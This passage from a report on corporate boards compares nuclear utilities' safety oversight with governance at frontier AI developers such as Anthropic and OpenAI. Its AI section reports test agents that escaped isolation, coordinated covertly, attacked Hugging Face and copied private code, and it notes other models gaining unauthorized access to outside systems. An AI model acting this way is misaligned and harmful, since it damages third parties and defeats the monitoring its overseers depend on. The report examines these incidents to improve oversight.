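| Average number of directors | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Independent directors | 90% | 86% |
| Average number of committees | 5.0 | 4.1 |
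| Board meetings a year | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Boards with an environment, health or safety committee | 45% | 15% |
| Boards with a science, technology or cybersecurity committee | 10% | 18% |
| Average service of independent directors | 6.8 years | 7.8 years |

Utilities in the Russell 3000 have about ten directors on average. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance links this board size to utilities' heavy load of regulation and risk oversight.

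Utilities have slightly larger and more independent boards than other companies, but their committees differ more. The share with an environment, health or safety committee was up from 33 percent a year earlier, according to Spencer Stuart's *2024 Utilities Sector Snapshot* (2024). Such a committee could spend its time on reactors, fallen power lines or carbon emissions, so the increase may have little to do with nuclear safety.

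The 1996 board of Northeast Utilities would fit easily into this table. It had 11 nominees, 10 of whom were not employees, and it met more often than today's average utility board. Nobody could have predicted the shutdown from these numbers. Directors' short average tenure is a more specific concern at nuclear companies, because a typical director would serve for about half the time that Allison and Carnesale expected a plant to take to build.

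Counting people with nuclear careers is a better measure of expertise, but the result depends on which group is counted. At Northeast Utilities, two of the 11 board nominees had nuclear careers. At Palisades, a Michigan plant owned by Holtec International, all three listed members of the safety review board have had long careers in nuclear power. One was CEO of the Canadian nuclear operator Bruce Power, another was vice president of Three Mile Island, and the third was chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power. However, they are not directors of the company and cannot replace its CEO or set its budget. A utility can therefore have extensive nuclear expertise in its organization without having much on its board.

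### How a safety finding reaches the board

Nuclear companies and their regulators have several ways to bring technical problems to people who can judge them. This section compares them using a hypothetical emergency cooling pump that fails its monthly test three times in a year. Mechanics repair the pump each time, but the failures come from an error in the original design that also affects other pumps.

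| Structure | Who examines the pump's record | Who hears first | Where the finding can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear committee of the board | Plant staff, then directors on the committee | The chief nuclear officer | In the summaries managers prepare for directors |
| Safety review board | Nuclear specialists | Senior executives | Between the executives and the directors |
| Industry peer review | INPO staff and people from other utilities | The plant's managers and the CEO | Between the CEO and the other directors |
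| Regulator's assessment of the board | Inspectors, who look mainly at how directors oversee safety | The directors and the company | If inspectors never ask about the pump |

A nuclear committee is the only one of these structures that consists of directors. NextEra Energy, which owns several reactors, has a nuclear committee and five others. Its 12 directors fill 28 committee seats, an average of more than two each, so members of the nuclear committee must also spend time on subjects such as audits and pay. A committee's main advantage is its authority. If its members learn about the pump, they can demand an explanation from the chief nuclear officer, bring the matter to the full board and help decide whether to keep the CEO.

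Before directors can respond to a problem at a plant, news of it has to reach them. The mechanic tells a supervisor, who tells the plant manager, who tells the chief nuclear officer, who tells the board committee. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an 80 percent chance of conveying how serious the problem is. The committee then has only a 41 percent chance of learning how serious it is, compared with 64 percent if there were two steps instead of four. A committee therefore needs at least one source outside the usual chain of command.

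A nuclear safety review board could help inform directors about problems at a plant. At Palisades, its members come from inside and outside the company and periodically examine equipment failures, proposed design changes and how well the staff corrects problems. A former plant manager who sees that the same pump has failed three times is likely to ask whether the repairs fixed the cause. But the review board reports to senior executives, so the directors may hear its criticism only if an executive passes it on.

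Northeast Utilities had a Nuclear Review Board that did not effectively pursue the errors in the safety analysis report. In 1996 the company replaced it with a more active one that included outside members. Outsiders have less reason to protect a colleague's earlier decisions, but they visit only occasionally and see what the staff have recorded. Giving the outside members a regular private meeting with the directors' nuclear committee would remove one step at which their findings could get lost.

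Industry peer review brings in people who can compare a plant with others. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island, partly because an accident at one company's plant would hurt all of them. Its teams, which include employees of other utilities, visit plants, watch people work and discuss the results with managers and the CEO. A visitor might recognize a design error in a pump because another plant had already found it.

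Under INPO's 2004 principles, directors should learn about such problems by visiting plants to judge managers at first hand and by receiving periodic briefings on the findings of oversight groups. But the principles make managers in the chain of command the primary source of information and the only source of direction. A single source of direction makes sense because operators in an emergency must know whose orders to follow. Relying on the same managers for most of the information is harder to defend, since they are the people the board has to judge.

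Peer reviewers may also find it awkward to press a powerful CEO. While Millstone's problems were building up, the CEO of Northeast Utilities was on INPO's board. This does not show that INPO was lenient with his company, and utilities' leaders all have an interest in preventing accidents at any plant. But an association whose members supervise it is less independent than a government agency.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) periodically assesses the boards of the companies it licenses. It regulates 35 licensed nuclear sites and expects each licensed company's board to have a suitable mix of qualified executives and independent outsiders. A parent company's representatives should not dominate the board, and the licensed company must be able to shut down its plant without asking the parent. ONR also expects companies to treat a change in board membership like other organizational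 changes that could affect safety. For example, a company about to lose its only director with nuclear experience would have to consider the consequences before that person left.

Inspectors watch board meetings to see whether directors challenge decisions. Shaw, one of these inspectors, finds that a board's safety committee works best when all its members are independent outsiders. That conflicts with the evidence that committees without insiders can lose information. Executives could supply some of that information by presenting their reports and then leaving before the discussion, but directors would still need other ways to check what they had heard.

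Shaw has sometimes seen managers give boards a single red, amber or green rating for a category as broad as nuclear safety, which could stay green while one pump kept failing. He recommends giving directors the detailed measures behind the rating, especially early signs of trouble in the equipment that protects against the worst accidents. He also recommends that directors visit the plant, compare the measures with what they find there and talk to workers without managers present. A director who made such a visit the day before each of seven board meetings would add about seven days of work a year, a large commitment for a part-time job.

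Executives' pay can undermine the board's oversight of safety. Shaw has seen boards reward managers for reducing the number of reportable injuries. The managers then argued over whether obvious injuries counted and encouraged hurt employees to return to work early. Even an honest injury count would not include a faulty pump that has not hurt anyone. Shaw cites the inquiry into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which criticized BP for rewarding personal safety without a comparable incentive to prevent major accidents.

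He also recommends that directors invite ONR to their meetings, so that they hear the regulator's views unfiltered by managers. Bad news would reach them more directly this way than through any committee. But the NRC wrote to each trustee of Northeast Utilities, and Millstone still deteriorated. A regulator who came back every year could ask what the directors had done about the last warning and whether they had checked the result themselves.

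## What the research implies for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are too few for a statistical study of their boards, so lessons for them have to come from studies of the conglomerates, drug companies and nuclear utilities they partly resemble.

### All three kinds of complexity

A frontier AI developer's directors face scientific complexity when they must judge whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a document for deciding when a model is safe to release. Applying it requires someone to judge whether a model has reached a "critical" level of ability in, for example, hacking, and whether the safeguards are strong enough. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and AI policy advocates who criticized OpenAI's restructuring, the company reached a preliminary view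 in August 2026 that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities.

A drug company's directors can compare trial results with a protocol that the FDA has agreed to, but an AI developer largely designs and grades its own tests, and the results surprise even specialists. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that very few people in machine learning had anticipated the current explosion of capabilities and risks.

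An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates the technical complexity. The company was testing its models' hacking skills by running many copies as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and copied some of its private code. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages as early as May but did not understand their significance. When a service the agents were using crashed, OpenAI rebuilt it and unintentionally wiped their message board. The company's monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

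A refinery's units are also tightly connected, but its fluids do not look for a way around a closed valve.

Organizational complexity comes more from rapid growth and unusual ownership than from having many business lines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organization chart published by The Information. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter.

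Anthropic also has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, as Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. That is about six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Holding back a model out of caution is expensive because the developer has to keep paying for its leased computers.

Google DeepMind does similar research inside a far more diversified company. Its parent, Alphabet, also sells advertising and cloud computing, owns YouTube and runs the Waymo robotaxi service. Profits from those businesses could cover the cost of a delayed model, although a delay would affect several divisions because Google also builds its models into search and other products. Alphabet's directors have many other subjects to cover, so they are more likely to run short of meeting time, and news from the laboratory has to pass through Alphabet's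 executives as well as DeepMind's. Anthropic's directors can spend most of a meeting on AI, but nearly all of the company's income depends on it. Like other stand-alone developers, Anthropic therefore has less money to fall back on if its board holds back a model.

### Anthropic's directors and the trust that elects them

Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Two special shares, neither of which carries a right to profits, largely determine who sits on the board:

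- The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them.
- The Class F share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

If most of the co-founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among public shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

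Anthropic's board had seven seats in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). CEO Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and venture capital investor Yasmin Razavi held three of them. The trust had filled three of its four seats with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, a physician-scientist who, Anthropic said when he was appointed, had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

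The trust is entitled to four of the seven board seats, but its fourth seat was vacant. Its directors held three of the six occupied seats, so they could not outvote the other three until the trust filled the vacancy. Under the rules before the offering, the CEO could break a tie.

The trustees also have an information problem, because they must judge directors who judge managers. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it wanted trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of the first five was Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, central banking and astrophysics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

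He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* that a trustee left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. The prospect of a job could make other trustees less willing to confront management, though the move does not show that this trustee had been lenient.

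### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, the special authority over safety belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group, and nearly all the directors sit on both boards. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release. When the company's own directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025.

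Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend all meetings of the company's board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the committee's other members as a technology founder, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. The general, Paul Nakasone, had commanded US Cyber Command. The committee still had four members in November 2025, when Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever delayed a release.

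Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had objected.

Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to meet another of the attorneys general's terms, which required that by late October a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

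### How the boards compare

The table uses the figures given earlier for other companies. Alphabet belongs in the first row.

| Company or group | Size of board | Technical background | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies | 10.7 on average | Varies with the business | 4.1 on average; 18% have one for science, technology or cybersecurity |
| Biotech companies | About 8 | Scientific degrees common | Some have a science committee, others an advisory board outside the board |
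| Nuclear operators | 11.2 on average at utilities; 12 at NextEra Energy | 2 nuclear specialists among 11 nominees at Northeast Utilities in 1996 | 5.0 on average at utilities; NextEra has a nuclear committee and five others |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 7 seats, 6 filled | One physician-scientist among four outside directors; AI expertise mainly from insiders | Nasdaq requires an audit committee, but lets a controlled company do without independent pay and nominating committees |
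| OpenAI, September 2026 | Two boards with nearly the same members | Two AI researchers on the safety committee | Safety and Security Committee; the restructuring terms also require audit, pay and nominating committees |

Anthropic has six directors, about as many as a small biotech company. The 846.8 million shares in its charitable fund are about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total value of roughly $1.4 trillion at the offering price. That is more than $200 billion per director, compared with $13 billion at Walmart in 2007. Market value is a poor measure of workload, but Anthropic's few directors are clearly responsible for a very large company.

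### Adding directors

Boards grow as companies get larger and more diversified, but the differences are modest and mostly related to organizational complexity. An additional director helps little with hard-to-see problems if he or she reads the same papers as the other directors. Committee work is a stronger argument for a larger board at Anthropic.

Suppose Anthropic's board has three committees with three seats each, and its four outside directors all count as independent and fill every seat. Adding a safety committee of the same size would raise the total from nine seats to twelve, or three per director. Faleye and colleagues linked this much committee work to worse acquisitions and lower value at companies that need a lot of advice. With eight outside directors, each would need only one or two seats. Anthropic could also reduce the load by using its exemption as a controlled company,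 but executives could then help set executive pay.

This arithmetic applies to any small board. The German evidence that large boards do harm concerns boards that already had at least 12 members, so it is not a strong objection to adding directors. Anthropic could fill its vacancy and add two directors without coming near that size. If the board had nine seats, the trust would have to elect at least five directors to keep a majority.

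Another generalist director would help Alphabet less. Its board's difficulty is finding time for AI among its other subjects, and adding a director leaves each one less time to speak.

### Specialists and insiders

A biotech board gains more from two specialists with different training than from one everyone defers to. OpenAI's committee comes close to this. Kolter and Christiano both come from AI research, and a general with experience of cyber operations would probably notice different problems. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of computer security as well as of research. Christiano contributed to an important method of training models with human feedback, so he is well placed to see its weaknesses but may be attached to it.

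None of Anthropic's outside directors made a career in AI research. Narasimhan knows how a company develops risky products under close regulation, and Liddell knows how to oversee a very large company's finances. But they would depend heavily on Amodei and his staff to learn whether a model is safe. The trust could fill its vacant seat with an AI specialist, although many people with the right knowledge probably work for a developer or own shares in one.

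In both biotech and frontier AI, outsiders need expert help to judge the research, so the evidence for specialists transfers well in that respect. But no study has established that scientists on a biotech board improve decisions about trials, and the experts on Clovis's board did not prevent its misleading figures. A specialist can make it possible for a board to challenge management, but someone still has to do it.

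Insiders already have the knowledge, and in Raheja's model they share it because they compete for the top job. That rivalry is unlikely to work at Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister, and the founders' voting power depends on a shared company, so neither has much to gain by exposing the other's mistakes. At OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman is the only manager on the board.

Duchin and colleagues' estimates, which later reanalysis undermined, would seem to favor more insiders on the board of a company that outsiders find so hard to learn about. But adding founders would give the board more members with the same interests. A developer could get some of the benefit of insiders by having its heads of safety and security meet the outside directors regularly without the CEO. OpenAI said in 2024 that its committee would have regular contact with staff from these teams. The arrangement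 works only if the CEO cannot easily punish someone for bringing bad news.

OpenAI's history also suggests a limit on what any mix of directors can achieve. The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The accusation fits Adams and Ferreira's model of a CEO who withholds information from the board, but the reasons for the firing remain contested. In the standard models, a board that decides to replace the CEO can do so, but OpenAI's directors also needed employees and investors to accept the decision.

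### What a safety committee can stop

A committee works best when its written duties match the danger, and the Clovis case showed this because they did not match there. OpenAI's committee has clearer authority than most boards' science or nuclear committees, and Kolter's testimony is good evidence that it has used this authority. But the public does not know how long the two delays lasted, what prompted them or how many releases went ahead without one. Managers can easily accept a one-week delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic would survive a missed revenue target. That would be a good test of OpenAI's committee too.

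The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, when there was no release to delay. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about these earlier failures. The committee also oversees safety practices, so it may have had the power to intervene, but it could not do so without knowing there was a problem.

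A nuclear operator's safety rules apply whenever the reactor is running. A developer's safety committee should likewise cover training and internal testing, and staff should have to tell the committee within a fixed time if a model escapes a test environment. The nuclear lesson transfers well because an AI agent can damage another company's systems before its developer sells access to it, whereas a drug usually does its worst harm only once people take it.

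The committee would also need help to follow up on such reports. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's committee, whose members all serve part-time, had any dedicated staff. A developer could give its committee a few engineers who work for the directors and can look at test records directly. The nuclear committee at Northeast Utilities got its own advisers only after all three Millstone reactors had shut down.

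Some developers don't need a separate safety committee. Anthropic has few outside directors and one main technology, so its whole board could review safety without adding another set of meetings. Alphabet has a better reason to create a committee because its full board has less time for any single subject.

### Outside auditors

Outside review can give directors information that managers have not selected. In the earlier worked example, such information helped far more than doubling the size of the board, and the same reasoning applies in any industry.

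Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

Without a common standard, an auditor can mainly check whether a company follows its own rules. Such a check would have been of limited use at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, did not specify safeguards for models with critical abilities, because the company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. An auditor could have found that OpenAI was following every written safeguard even though the most important ones did not exist. Marcus found a similar gap between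 compliance and safety at nuclear plants with weak records.

At first, these audits will probably add to directors' work, as audits of financial controls did after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Someone on an AI developer's board will have to approve the auditor's assignment, read the findings and check that managers have fixed the problems.

Some of an auditor's findings will be false alarms. Suppose an auditor examines 200 safety controls, ten of which do not work. If it detects 80 percent of the broken controls and wrongly flags 5 percent of the working ones, it will report eight real problems and nine or ten false ones. Directors would need technical help to tell them apart.

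Audits could reduce directors' workload once the methods are reliable. Directors already rely on accountants to check a company's inventory instead of counting it themselves. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that monitors had run on every test of a dangerous ability. The directors could then spend their meeting judging whether the results justified going ahead, which the auditor cannot do for them.

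How much work an auditor saves outside directors also depends on who receives the findings. If the auditor reports to the managers who run the tests, criticism can fail to reach the board, as happened with the quality staff's warnings at Northeast Utilities. If the auditor reports to a committee of outside directors, those directors have more to do but are more likely to hear bad news.

An annual audit would still miss events that unfold in a few weeks. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is willing to have embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine models from inside the company. These evaluators could notice problems sooner, but might become less critical of staff they saw every day.

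### Reasons the lessons may not transfer

AI developers may move too fast for a part-time board. S&P 500 boards meet about once every 51 days. At OpenAI, 19 days passed between June 27, when responders linked the suspicious activity to the test, and July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That whole period could have fallen between two regular meetings.

The need for speed is a serious objection to having directors approve each decision, but it also strengthens the case for writing rules in advance. For example, a board could require that a test stop if an AI system escapes the test environment, and restart only when someone outside the project approves. Drug companies set stopping rules before a trial for a similar reason. Such rules can cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, and AI systems have already surprised their developers.

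Most board studies also measure whether directors raised profits, share prices or Tobin's Q. These mainly reflect what shareholders gain, so they are the wrong outcomes for this purpose. When Anthropic introduced its trust, it argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well if a company greatly harms or benefits people who have no contract with it. If cautious directors lowered a developer's Q by 2 percent, that would not show whether the public was better or worse off.

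The nuclear cases are more relevant here, since a reactor accident can hurt people far from the plant. But regulators kept Millstone shut for years, so its owner paid heavily for poor oversight even without an accident. An AI developer might bear a smaller share of the harm it causes. Anthropic and OpenAI have legal structures meant to make directors consider the public, but there is almost no evidence on whether such structures change directors' decisions.

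AI developers also lack a long accident record. Nuclear engineers can use decades of data on pumps and valves to estimate how often they will fail. If an AI developer ran 30 major tests without an escape, the risk could still be almost 10 percent per test. At a risk of 9.5 percent, the developer would have a 5 percent chance of getting through all 30 safely. This calculation also assumes that the model stays the same, but developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Directors should therefore put less weight on a clean record than a nuclear board could, and more on near misses. Near misses are no longer rare, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

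The AI industry has no mature equivalent of INPO's peer reviews of nuclear plants. Utilities traditionally served separate territories, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and try to keep their methods secret. In 2024 OpenAI was considering a center for AI companies to share information about cyber threats, but the center would not have assessed how well each company managed its own models.

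Independent researchers do some of this work. METR and Redwood Research, for example, published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. But INPO's teams include people from other utilities, and an AI developer's directors cannot yet ask a similar team, with people from other developers, how their company compares with its rivals. Until they can, they will have to rely more on their own specialists and on auditors whose methods are still new.
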